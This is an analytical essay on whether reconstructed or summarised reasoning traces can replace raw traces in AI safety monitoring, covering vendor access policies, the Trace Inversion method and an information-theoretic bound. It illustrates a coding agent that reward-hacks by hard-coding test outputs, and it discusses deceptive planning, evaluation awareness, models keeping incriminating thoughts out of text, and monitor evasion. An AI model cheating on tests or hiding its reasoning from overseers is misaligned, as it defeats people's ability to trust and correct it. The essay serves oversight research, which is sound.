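# Why reconstructed chains of thought cannot replace raw reasoning traces in safety monitoring

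## What outsiders can see of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers and safety researchers read these traces for signs that a model is cheating on a task, misleading its users or recognising that it is being tested. People outside the company usually cannot read them, because the large vendors send their customers a shortened version of the trace, or no trace at all.

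Suppose a customer asks a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) to repair a function that miscounts the days between two dates. The project's three automated tests all fail at first, and a few minutes later they all pass. According to the summary above the answer, the model found and corrected an error in the leap-year handling and confirmed that the tests pass. But in its reasoning, the model wrote that the leap-year logic was a tangle, that the tests only use three pairs of dates, and that it would return the right number for those pairs and leave the rest alone. The function still miscounts for most other dates.

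The raw trace of this run is the text exactly as the model generated it, including the lines about the three pairs of dates. The developer has it, and a selected outside evaluator, such as a testing body with an agreement with the developer, sometimes gets it too. The summary is a shorter text, usually made from the raw trace by another model, and it is the most that an ordinary paying user gets. A reconstruction is a full-length reasoning text written by a model that has never seen the raw trace and works from the prompt, the answer and perhaps the summary. Anybody can have one made. For this run, it might well contain several sensible paragraphs about leap years, because the summary points to them.

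The customer also has the edited file, and anyone who opens it will find three hard-coded numbers. A careful reader can therefore detect the cheat without the raw trace, using only the visible record (the prompt, the summary, the agent's actions, its answer and the token counts). The raw trace makes the cheat easier to find, and it is evidence about whether the agent misunderstood the job or chose to dodge it. The actions may reveal much less in a run with several hundred edits, or in one where the misleading step is a sentence in a report rather than a line of code.

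The agent was reward hacking, or cheating, because it got a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. If it had then worked out how to word its final message to keep the customer from opening the file, that would have been deceptive planning, which means reasoning about how to mislead users or overseers while presenting the work as honest. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model verbalises this awareness when it writes, for example, "these dates look like a benchmark, so I had better follow the instructions to the letter".

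A monitor is a person or, more often, another model that reads a run and scores how suspicious it is. It might give the date run nine out of ten with the raw trace and two out of ten with only the summary. Researchers judge a monitor by two rates. The catch rate is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags. If agents cheat in 100 runs and the monitor flags 80 of them, the catch rate is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags. If it flags 99 of 9,900 honest runs, the false positive rate is 1%. A catch rate means little without the false positive rate, since a monitor that flags every run catches every cheat. Even a low false positive rate can still leave reviewers with too many false alarms. In these 10,000 runs, 99 of the monitor's 179 flags are false, which is more than half.

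Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. If a model reaches an answer immediately and then writes a page of derivation that played no part in reaching it, the trace is unfaithful, even if it reads well. Monitorability, a less strict requirement, is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from the text available to it. If the agent had mentioned hard-coding the three results but given a false reason for it, its trace would be partly unfaithful, but a monitor would still catch the hard-coding.

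### The case for reading traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out the current argument for treating traces as a safety instrument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several independent research groups. The argument starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models. Each time a Transformer produces a token (a word or a piece of one), information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. People can by default read that text because models learn to write from human language.

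This argument from necessity covers only tasks hard enough to need written reasoning. For easier tasks, Korbak and colleagues rely on models' propensity to think out loud even when they don't need to, although nothing guarantees that they will. They add that when developers reward a model only for its final result, training puts less pressure on the trace than on the answer to look good, so the trace may contain things that would lower the answer's reward. Models caught misbehaving have written "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their traces.

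These points about the raw trace do not apply to summaries or reconstructions. A summary is not part of the computation that led to the answer, and the vendor prepares it for customers, so the vendor has a reason to make it look good. A reconstruction is even further removed from that computation, because it is written by a different model that never worked on the task with those intermediate thoughts. Either text may be accurate, but showing that requires separate evidence.

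Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even the raw trace is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and a more capable model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. They warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety by itself when the model could have done the reasoning without writing it down.

### What vendors return in late 2026

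*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the most recent comparison of vendors, classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use. It classes chain-of-thought monitoring as deployable today and lists three vendors that offer it. The entries rest on copies of the vendors' documentation from 22 May 2026. Of the three, only the OpenAI entry agrees fully with the vendors' own guides, which are Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's guide to the Gemini API.

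| Vendor | Ansari's entry | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries only | No | On request | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic | Raw text, a summary or a signature, as the customer chooses | No | On request; by default on older models | Yes |
| Google (Gemini API) | Full text in the Vertex AI console, a signature only through the API | No | On request | Yes |

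Ansari's entry for Anthropic is wrong for current models. It lists "enabled" as a display mode that returns the raw text, but in Anthropic's documentation that setting turns on reasoning for certain older models and does not control display. Anthropic states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older models get a summary by default. Newer models return an empty field by default, along with a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the customer cannot read. The customer's software sends it back at the next turn so that the model can continue. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts the reasoning to stop others from training rival models on it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround, since several of the newest models may refuse.

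Ansari's description would have fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries. In January, four months before Ansari's copies, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, described this difference in *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). McCanna reported in a personal blog post, *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, that Anthropic would supply full thinking output under an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's sentence about display settings neither confirms nor rules that out, and one blogger's reading of an earlier page is thin support.

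OpenAI hides raw reasoning tokens from users of its hosted models. Customers can ask for a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. In November 2026, when its guide recommended GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, OpenAI still described stored reasoning as opaque to the customer. Customers who ask for a summary have not always received one. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be OpenAI staff called missing summaries for the older o3 model "known and expected", particularly when the model was given tools. Coding agents use tools, so summaries were especially likely to be missing from the kind of run that a monitor would most want to read. The same person promised that the improved summaries already in place for GPT-5 would reach o3 later.

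The sources disagree about Google partly because they describe different products. Ansari found that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, shows the full thinking in its console but returns only an encrypted signature through the API. The Gemini API returns only summaries, and only to customers who switch them on. Its guide does not cover the Vertex console, so Ansari's finding about the console is unconfirmed. Google used to let users read raw thoughts but later replaced them with summaries. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called the change "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model performed as before, but developers lost information they could use to find out why an agent went wrong.

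All three companies charge for the full length of the reasoning and show customers how many tokens it took, but this count doesn't reveal what the reasoning contained. In a sample response that OpenAI publishes for developers, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or about 86%, are hidden reasoning.

Models with public weights are the exception, because anyone can download and run them and read their raw traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its gpt-oss models can pass on the raw trace, which OpenAI does not do for its own hosted models. Researchers need no agreement to study these traces, but their findings may not hold for the closed models that most customers use.

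### How summaries are made

Anthropic discloses the most about its summaries. A separate model writes them, and the model doing the task never receives them. The summariser works while the reasoning is still under way, so customers can follow along with little delay. On Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic says summarising "preserves the key ideas" but gives no figures to support this. For safety reasons, it may also return part of the reasoning only in encrypted form. OpenAI offers concise and detailed summarisers, depending on the model. Google describes its summaries as versions of the model's raw thoughts and can send them in parts during the run.

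The vendors' guides do not include the summariser's instructions. A customer cannot tell from the guides whether the summariser is told to leave anything out, how often it drops or alters a point, or whether anyone has checked it on runs where the model misbehaved. These gaps matter for the date run, because a summariser told to keep the key ideas could report the diagnosis of the leap-year error and the passing tests but drop one sentence about three pairs of dates, and the summary would still be adequate by any ordinary standard. The newsletter post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, written when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model, complained that no tools existed for comparing summaries with full traces. Such a tool would not help customers much, because the comparison needs both texts and they have only the summary.

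OpenAI's own example shows how little a reader can infer from the summary alone. When asked for the capital of France, the model answers in one sentence. The summary of its reasoning has a heading and four sentences, written in the first person, and includes the idea that since Paris is famous for its art and history "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". OpenAI does not print the raw trace beside the summary, so readers cannot tell whether the model thought this or the summariser made it up to fill out a trivial trace. The first person also makes it easy to mistake the summariser's words for the model's own.

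### From missing evidence to a right of access

The case for opening raw traces to outsiders starts from the factual claim that summaries and reconstructions leave out what a monitor needs to find reward hacking, deceptive planning and evaluation awareness, and draws the policy conclusion that some outsiders need the raw traces. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that because third parties have few means of checking summaries, businesses using AI in critical work, safety researchers and regulators should get graduated access to the reasoning behind the summaries.

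This inference depends on two further conditions. First, the raw trace has to contain what the summary lacks. If the agent had hard-coded its three results without writing anything about it, an evaluator with the raw trace would know no more than the customer. Second, the trace has to add something to the evidence from the agent's actions, which were damning enough by themselves in the date run. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answers may well differ between cheating, deception and evaluation awareness.

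Even when a trace passes both tests, the developer already has it and can run its own monitors on it. An outsider's reading is useful only if the developer misses things or has reasons to keep quiet about what it finds, or if the public has good grounds for wanting a second opinion. Someone also has to show that the benefit outweighs the harm of releasing the traces. Korbak and colleagues, who argued for reading traces, made no recommendation on whether to show them to users, because they feared that developers would come under pressure to train the traces to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports monitoring, declined to recommend public disclosure for much the same reason in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Neither paper discusses letting a few evaluators read traces under contract, which would put far less of that pressure on developers.

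## Trace Inversion, an experiment in rebuilding hidden reasoning

If reconstructions were good enough for monitoring, outsiders would not need raw traces. The most fully documented reconstruction method is Trace Inversion, which three researchers at Cornell Tech published in March 2026 and later revised. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) wanted to show that rivals can train on a substitute for a model's reasoning even when the vendor hides the original. Fear of such training is one reason vendors keep reasoning secret. The researchers were not trying to help auditors, but they had to rebuild thousands of traces, and for one model they could compare the results with the originals.

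### How the inversion model learns

The method needs an open model to stand in for the closed one. Zhang and colleagues call this stand-in the surrogate. They took 10,000 problems from a public collection of mathematics, science, programming and logic questions, and gathered the surrogate's trace and answer for each. Another model then cut each trace down to a summary, in imitation of what vendors show their customers. On these examples they trained an inversion model to work backwards. It received the problem, the answer and the summary, and had to produce the trace. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it to minimise this quantity:

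L = E[ −log p(t′ | x′, y′, b′) ]

Here x′ is the problem, y′ the surrogate's answer, b′ the summary and t′ the surrogate's trace. The term p is the probability that the inversion model gives to that trace given the other three, and E is the average over the training examples. The model predicts the trace one token at a time, and its penalty is larger when it gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. For cases without a summary, the researchers train a separate model without b′.

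Once trained, the inversion model receives a problem with the closed model's answer and summary, and writes a trace to match. The closed model's own trace is not an input. The inversion model has learned how the surrogate tends to reason toward a given kind of answer, and it applies that pattern to the closed model's answers.

### How close the rebuilt traces come

Zhang's team could not compare traces rebuilt from a closed model with the originals, so they measured accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They gave the inversion model only R1's answers and short summaries, then compared each rebuilt trace with the one R1 had written. In the test they consider realistic, the surrogate was R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model much weaker than R1. As a baseline, they asked the untrained Qwen model to write the missing reasoning. R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens.

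| How the trace was rebuilt | Summary available | Average length in tokens | Token-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Yes | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Prompting alone | No | 1,040 | 37.6 | 18.0 |
| Inversion model trained on R1-Distill | Yes | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Inversion model trained on R1-Distill | No | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |

Training clearly helps, but R1-Distill is a convenient surrogate because DeepSeek trained it on R1's output, so its text is already much like R1's. Someone rebuilding a closed model's traces would usually have to start from a surrogate whose output is less like the target's.

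The length column shows only that the trained model writes about as much as R1. The "81% token recovery" that Zhang and colleagues also report matches the ratio of the two average lengths, 4,972 to 6,131. A text of the right length on any subject would score the same, so the figure doesn't show how much of the original text they recovered.

Token-overlap F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the rebuilt text's words that also occur in the real trace with the share of the real trace's words that also occur in the rebuilt text. It ignores word order. ROUGE-L takes some account of order by finding the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same sequence, with gaps allowed. Neither metric measures meaning. Suppose the real trace in the date run contained a plan to cheat, "I will return the three values the tests expect, not repair the rule", and the reconstruction turned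 it into a refusal, "I will repair the rule, not return the three values the tests expect". The two sentences use the same thirteen words, so their F1 is 100. Their ROUGE-L is 69, far above anything in the table.

Two texts on the same mathematics problem will share a good deal of vocabulary because both name the variables, quote the conditions and arrive at the same number. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) recorded the reasoning of Qwen3-14B on the same problems under slightly different instructions, and the pairs of genuine traces had a ROUGE-L of between 33 and 40. The inverted traces for R1 scored 24.8. The comparison is rough, because the models and problem samples differ, but it suggests that the inverted traces are further from the real ones than a second attempt by the same model would be, and even a second attempt is not a record of the first. Lu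 and colleagues themselves call ROUGE-L "insufficient for reasoning equivalence".

The scores without a summary are more informative for an auditor than the headline figures. Apart from the answer, the summary is the only information the inversion model gets from the run it reconstructs. Removing it lowers F1 by less than four points and ROUGE-L by about three. With prompting alone, the scores were slightly better without the summary. So most of the measured resemblance comes from the problem, the answer and how such models generally write, and rather little comes from what happened in that particular run.

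### Why a false trace can still teach

Zhang and colleagues treat the overlap scores as secondary evidence. Their main test is whether a student model reasons better after training on the inverted traces. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.0% after training on R1's answers and summaries, 71.8% after training on inverted traces, and 79.8% after training on the real ones.

The gain from 63.0% to 71.8% overstates the benefit of inverted traces, because Qwen already scored 71.2% before this training. Training on short answers had lowered its score to 63.0%, and most of the gain came from avoiding that drop. The result on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, is better evidence for the method. Qwen rose from 28.3% before training to 36.3% with inverted traces and 44.8% with real ones. On programming, a second student model, Llama, ended up below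 its starting score. Zhang's team suspect that long, mathematical-sounding traces had interfered with its coding ability.

They then applied the method to a closed model, GPT-5 mini in the March version of the paper (the revision uses GPT-5.4 mini). Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost about $70. Qwen reached 77.6% on MATH500 when trained on traces from an inversion model that had learned from R1's traces, compared with 56.8% when trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries alone. But Qwen scored slightly higher, 79.8%, when trained directly on R1's traces, which have no connection with GPT-5 mini. A high score therefore does not require recovering GPT-5 mini's reasoning. When the surrogate was the weak R1-Distill, inversion raised the score to 73.2%, from 63.2% with the surrogate's own traces, so GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries were contributing something. We cannot tell from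 Qwen's score whether the reconstructed traces describe GPT-5 mini's thinking accurately.

A student needs a sound route from the problem to the answer, and most problems have several. A textbook's worked solution teaches algebra well even though it looks nothing like the author's scrap paper. A student may not even need every step to be sound. In one comparison in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), small models trained on deliberately incorrect traces got 79.3% of final answers right, against 82.0% for those trained on correct traces. The accuracy of their intermediate steps was 21.6% and 60.0% respectively. An observer could infer almost nothing about which traces were correct from final scores that close.

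Further training can hide the difference between rebuilt and real traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a small model with no special training to expand the summaries of several closed models into full traces. They trained students on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Students trained on traces rebuilt from the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini performed about as well as students that had started from real traces. The experiments covered only mathematics and small students. In this setting a trace only has to give the student a useful start for reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues note that the rebuilt traces "need not be faithful" to the hidden ones.

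Reconstructed traces are not always good training data, either. When Lu and colleagues tested trace inversion on Qwen3-14B, it remained effective for contest mathematics, but the student scored 2.6% on a programming benchmark, compared with 14.7% using real traces. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled work in which reasoning written to fit a known answer was worse for training, even when the answer was correct. A trace's usefulness for training varies with the subject, the student and the later training, so an auditor who wants to know whether the trace is true has to compare it with the original. *Compress-Distill* (2026) takes a similar view of shortened traces and checks them separately, because a student's poor score could result from a corrupted trace or from the student imitating it badly.

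For closed models, Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their inverted traces match the true ones. They add that this does not matter in practice as long as the traces improve the student model. That is right for training a student, but an auditor needs the traces to match.

### Missing dead ends and invented ones

One of the paper's examples is meant to show that an inverted trace can be better than the real one. The problem is to prove that x² + y² < 1 for positive numbers x and y with x³ + y³ = x − y. In the excerpt from R1's real trace, R1 tries an inequality about averages but doubts it will help, substitutes x = y + k but gives up when the expression gets complicated, and then tries something else. The inverted trace starts with the ratio t = y/x, rewrites the claim in terms of t and finishes the proof in a few lines. A teacher would prefer it because it has none of the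 original's backtracking and dead ends.

An auditor would prefer a messy trace, because an abandoned attempt can show that a model knew a result was wrong, or that it saw an honest solution and found it too laborious. In the date run, the agent remarked that the leap-year logic was a tangle, which explains why it then decided to return three fixed numbers. A reconstruction that moves smoothly from the bug report to the repair leaves out that remark. It also leaves out options that the model considered and rejected. If an agent thinks about editing the tests and decides against it, neither its actions nor its answer will show that it had the idea, though an evaluator would very much want to know.

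It is unclear how often inversion removes such passages, because the claim of cleaner reasoning rests on a single pair of excerpts and no count. A similar pattern appears in *The Distillation Game* (2026), which examines ways of altering a model's traces to make them harder to copy. In its examples, which are also hand-picked, one method usually kept the logical structure but removed most of the hesitation, backtracking and repetition, and sometimes took a different valid route to the same answer.

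Other inverted traces in Zhang's paper are full of "Wait", "Hmm" and second thoughts, as one would expect from a model trained on thousands of traces that contain them. This is arguably worse for an auditor than a clean text. One problem is to find how many terms remain after expanding (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶ and collecting like terms. Near its end, the real trace includes a warning against assuming that the exponents of y and z must both be even, when only their sum has to be. The inverted trace reaches the same correct total but describes a different mistake, a miscount in a small trial case that gave three terms instead of four. Nothing in the printed parts of R1's trace corresponds to that miscount, so a reader with only the reconstruction would find a believable admission of an error that R1 may never have made.

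In the prompting baseline, when no summary is available, the model is instructed to raise doubts and resolve them, and to explore alternative approaches, "even ones that are discarded". Any dead ends that result come from the prompt. The trained inversion model gets no such instruction, but its training rewards it for producing hesitations where R1-Distill would have had them. A "Wait" in either reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the original model stopped to reconsider. An auditor who treated it as evidence could clear a model that cheated, or attribute a suspicious hesitation to an honest one.

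Safety researchers have deliberately produced bad reasoning with almost the same setup. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model to justify predetermined conclusions, in order to test methods for detecting this behavior. The training prompts included the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning for this answer". An inversion model is also given the conclusion before it writes the trace. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats this as a general fault of reasoning written backwards from answers, which can merely justify a commitment already made.

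### No test yet on misbehaviour

All the experiments with Trace Inversion used questions in mathematics, science, code and logic, and scored the students on benchmarks of the same kind. The models had no tests to tamper with and no user to mislead, and nobody looked for remarks about being evaluated. The results therefore don't show how often reconstructed traces would reveal reward hacking, deceptive planning or evaluation awareness. There is some reason to expect that they would seldom do so, because the surrogate's traces came from ordinary problem-solving and gave the inversion model little chance to learn what a trace looks like when the answer conceals something.

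Later work on reconstruction has mostly aimed at better training data. *RECAST* (2026) rebuilds traces from final answers and automatically checks their length, their consistency with the answer and whether the answer leaks into the reasoning. The word "auditable" in its full title might suggest a use in oversight, but the paper acknowledges that "a well-structured trace can still be a post-hoc rationalization". *TraceForge* (2026) trains its generator using a critic, a model trained to tell genuine traces from generated ones, with the genuine traces taken from the student's own model family. This should worry auditors, because the better the method works, the more natural the reconstruction will look, without becoming any more accurate about the model whose answer it explains.

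In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest to an observational use. They elicit written reasoning from closed models to compare how the models solve problems, again in mathematics, science and code. They distinguish this from Trace Inversion, which writes a trace after the fact, but still warn that their own texts may be rationalisations. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) checks a model with a method also called trace inversion, which works in the opposite direction. It needs the model's actual trace, from which it rebuilds the question to see whether the model was answering what the user had asked. If not, the model should decline to answer.

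A direct test could be run with open models. Researchers could collect runs in which a model is known to have cheated, along with honest runs on the same tasks. They would then hide the raw traces and rebuild them from the answers and summaries. The same monitor would score the raw and rebuilt traces from every run at the same false positive rate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

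## What a reconstruction can and cannot reveal about a single run

Nobody has published the direct test, but part of its outcome follows from probability theory alone. A reconstructor (the model that writes the reconstruction) works only from material the auditor can already see, so the same upper limit applies to what its text can add, however capable it is.

### The argument in symbols

For a single run, M is the true-or-false claim that an auditor wants to check, in this case that the raw trace contains a plan to cheat. V is the visible record, and R is the reconstruction. The reconstructor never receives the raw trace. It writes R from V, adding some randomness of its own because language models choose each token partly by chance. Trace Inversion works this way.

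Under these conditions M, V and R form a Markov chain, written M → V → R, which means that R depends on M only through V. If two runs have the same visible record and only one of them hides a plan, the reconstructor gets the same input for both, so it is as likely to write any given text for one run as for the other.

Mutual information, I(M;V), measures in bits how much V reduces a reader's uncertainty about M on average. That uncertainty, H(M), is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a settled fact. If one run in ten hides a plan, it is 0.47 bits. Writing H(M|V) for the average uncertainty that remains after reading the record, we have I(M;V) = H(M) − H(M|V). The data-processing inequality then states:

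I(M;R) ≤ I(M;V)

The reconstruction carries at most as much information about the plan as the visible record does. To prove this, suppose an auditor reads both texts, and add up what the auditor learns about M in two different orders:

I(M;V) + I(M;R|V) = I(M;R) + I(M;V|R)

On the left side, the auditor reads the record and then the reconstruction, and on the right side the order is reversed. The totals are equal because the auditor ends up with the same two texts. The term I(M;R|V) is the information about M that the reconstruction adds for someone who already has the record. It is zero because, once the record is fixed, the reconstruction can vary only through the reconstructor's randomness, which is independent of M. The term I(M;V|R) cannot be negative, since extra evidence never increases uncertainty on average. So I(M;V) is at least as large as I(M;R).

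The zero term matters more to auditors than the inequality because they have the record. If an auditor has already extracted all the information V contains about the plan, reading R should not change the probability they assign to the plan.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information a monitor needs to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are about equally likely. It needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. They derived these figures for monitors that read raw traces, but the bound they used, Fano's inequality, applies to any kind of evidence. If a visible record carries only 0.1 bits about such a question, no reconstruction made from it can get a reader to 70% accuracy.

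### A thousand runs that look the same

Suppose 1,000 runs have identical visible records, and the raw traces of 100 of them contain a plan to cheat. (The numbers are invented.) A reconstructor that writes a cheating trace 10% of the time will do so, on average, for 10 of those 100 runs and 90 of the other 900. An auditor who flags every run with a cheating reconstruction will then flag about 100 runs, of which about 10 contain a plan. The probability of a plan is 10% whether or not a run is flagged, the same as before the audit, so flagging works no better than choosing 100 runs at random.

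*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) contains a similar toy case, with two types of reasoning and two types of output. When each type of reasoning leads to both types of output equally often, seeing the reasoning does not reduce uncertainty about the output, so the mutual information between them is zero.

Now suppose a monitor reads the raw traces, finds 60 of the 100 plans, and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 innocent runs. Of its 69 flags, 60 are correct, so a flag raises the probability of a plan from 10% to 87%. This monitor is not very good, since it misses 40 plans in the text, and about 4% of the runs it passes contain one. Its verdicts still provide 0.19 of the 0.47 bits needed to determine whether a run contains a plan, while the reconstruction provides none.

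Having the reconstructor write cheating traces more often doesn't help. If it writes one 80% of the time, it catches 80% of cheating runs, compared with the monitor's 60%. But it also flags 80% of innocent runs, 720 in total, so the probability that a flagged run involved cheating is still 10%.

Suppose next that the summary mentions the plan in 15 of the 100 runs that had one and never mentions one in an innocent run. A reconstructor that follows the summary will write a plan into those 15 traces. For the other 85, it has the same input as for the 900 innocent runs, so any plan it writes there is again a guess. If it keeps guessing at a rate of 10%, it will on average correctly write a plan into 8.5 of the 85 traces and wrongly write one into 90 of the 900.

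| What the reader goes by | Flags among the 100 runs with a plan | Flags among the 900 without | Probability of a plan after a flag | Probability after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with a plan 10% of the time | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Reconstruction with a plan 80% of the time | 80 | 720 | 10% | 10% |
| Summary that mentions 15 of the plans | 15 | 0 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Reconstruction from that summary, guessing elsewhere | 23.5 | 90 | 21% | 8.6% |
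| Raw trace, read by an imperfect monitor | 60 | 9 | 87% | 4.3% |

The reconstruction from the summary contains 23.5 plans, 15 of which were already in the summary. The other 8.5 are lucky guesses, and the reader can't separate them from the 90 false accusations. The 15 real finds are now mixed in with 98.5 guesses, though a reader could recover them at once by going back to the summary.

The argument applies to each record separately, so it doesn't require runs to have identical records, which real runs hardly ever do. If a record supports a given probability of a plan, such as 10% or 70%, a reconstruction made from that record doesn't change that probability.

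### When the visible record is enough

The visible record can still be excellent evidence. Anwar's team prove that when a property depends only on the prompt and the output, such as whether a piece of code bypasses its tests, an ideal reader of the output judges it at least as well as an ideal reader of the trace. This is because the trace reader has to predict the output, which the other reader can see. In their example, the trace describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the code crashes because of a detail that the model settled only when writing it.

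In the date run, an ideal reader can tell from the three hard-coded numbers alone that the agent cheated. But the file doesn't reveal whether the agent planned to cheat, because an agent that misread the job could leave the same file as one that decided to dodge it. The proof doesn't cover M as defined above, because the content of the trace is not a property of the output. It doesn't cover evaluation awareness either, since a model can recognise a test and still give the answer it would have given otherwise.

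Because actual monitors fall short of ideal ones, a trace can be worth reading even when the output contains the answer. Anwar and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a trace monitor to beat an output monitor. The trace must hold more information that such monitors can use than the output does, by a margin larger than the two monitors' combined shortfalls. Long agent runs plausibly meet this condition more often than short ones, because a monitor can easily lose track of hundreds of edits.

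The visible record also includes token counts, which reveal something about the hidden trace. Zhang and colleagues calculated the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden traces by subtracting the visible tokens from the billed total, and found that the typical summary was about a quarter as long as the trace behind it. A very long trace before a very short answer suggests that the model struggled. If 30 of the 100 runs with a plan and 90 of the 900 without one exceeded 20,000 tokens, a count above that threshold would raise the probability of a plan from 10% to 25%. But the auditor can read the count directly from the bill, and passing it to a reconstructor will make the text longer without adding evidence.

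### Evidence that a weak monitor overlooks

There is a real gap in the argument so far. Mutual information describes a reader who extracts everything that a text contains, and no actual monitor does. In Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, the measure depends on the reader. Let F be the set of prediction rules that a particular monitor is able to apply. Each rule gives M a probability and pays a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. H_F(M) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in F can reach without evidence, H_F(M|V) is the lowest with the record in hand, and the usable information is the difference:

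I_F(V → M) = H_F(M) − H_F(M|V)

If F contains every conceivable rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If F is limited, processing can increase the quantity, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about their subject, because unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, but a person can use only the plain version. Similarly, the encrypted copies of reasoning that leading vendors send to their customers' software hold the entire trace, but a customer who reads them without decrypting them learns nothing about the plan. However, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, exploited a flaw in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled these copies and recovered readable reasoning without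 the key. Text recovered this way comes from the raw trace and is not a reconstruction, so V excludes the encrypted copies.

A reconstruction could help a weak monitor in the same way. Suppose the monitor reads prose well and code badly. In the date run it sees a reassuring summary and a file it can't judge, so it gives the run two out of ten. A stronger reconstructor notices the three constants and writes a trace in which the agent decides to return fixed values. The monitor now gives the run nine out of ten. The inequality doesn't rule out this real improvement, but the evidence was already in the file. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, a feature computed from data creates no new information and "can only make existing information more usable".

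An auditor can get this benefit without trusting the reconstruction by checking each incriminating sentence against the record. If the file contains three constants, the file is the evidence, and the reconstruction only helped the auditor find it. Any sentence the record doesn't support is a guess. Asking the stronger model to inspect the record and list whatever looks wrong, with line numbers, would probably be simpler, and it would give the weak monitor the same help without an invented chain of thought.

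A reconstruction can also make a weak monitor worse. Anwar's team divide a practical monitor's error into an information gap, which is a failure to interpret the reasoning, and an elicitation error, which is a failure to recognise what it is looking for. They expect the elicitation error to be larger with current models, and one of their examples is a monitor distracted by misleading rationalisations. A reconstruction that presents the three constants as a sensible lookup table would be such a rationalisation, and the weak monitor might then miss a cheat that it had some chance of catching from the file alone.

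### Base rates

One could object that a reconstructor contains information the auditor lacks. Suppose a vendor trained one on thousands of raw traces from the model being audited. The reconstructor would have learned how often that model plans to cheat on a given type of task, which the auditor may not know.

That is information about a population of runs. If 100 out of 1,000 reconstructions contain a plan, and the reconstructor is well calibrated, the auditor learns that about 10% of such runs hide one. This could help in deciding whether to deploy the model or how many runs to inspect by hand, but not which ones to inspect. The reconstructor in the example above was perfectly calibrated, since it wrote a plan in exactly the right share of cases, but its flags were still useless for identifying the runs that hid one.

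In the formal argument, everything the reconstructor has learned is in its weights, and its training ended before the run began. Given those weights and the visible record, any remaining variation in the reconstructed text is still due only to chance. The exception is when the training data included the raw trace of the run under audit. The reconstructor might then have memorised the trace, in which case its output would be a leaked copy.

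Reconstructing the same run many times doesn't reveal whether the model had a plan in that run. If about 10 of 100 reconstructions contain a plan, generating 10,000 will only give an auditor a more precise estimate of that 10% rate. Agreement between reconstructions isn't corroboration, because they all come from the same guess.

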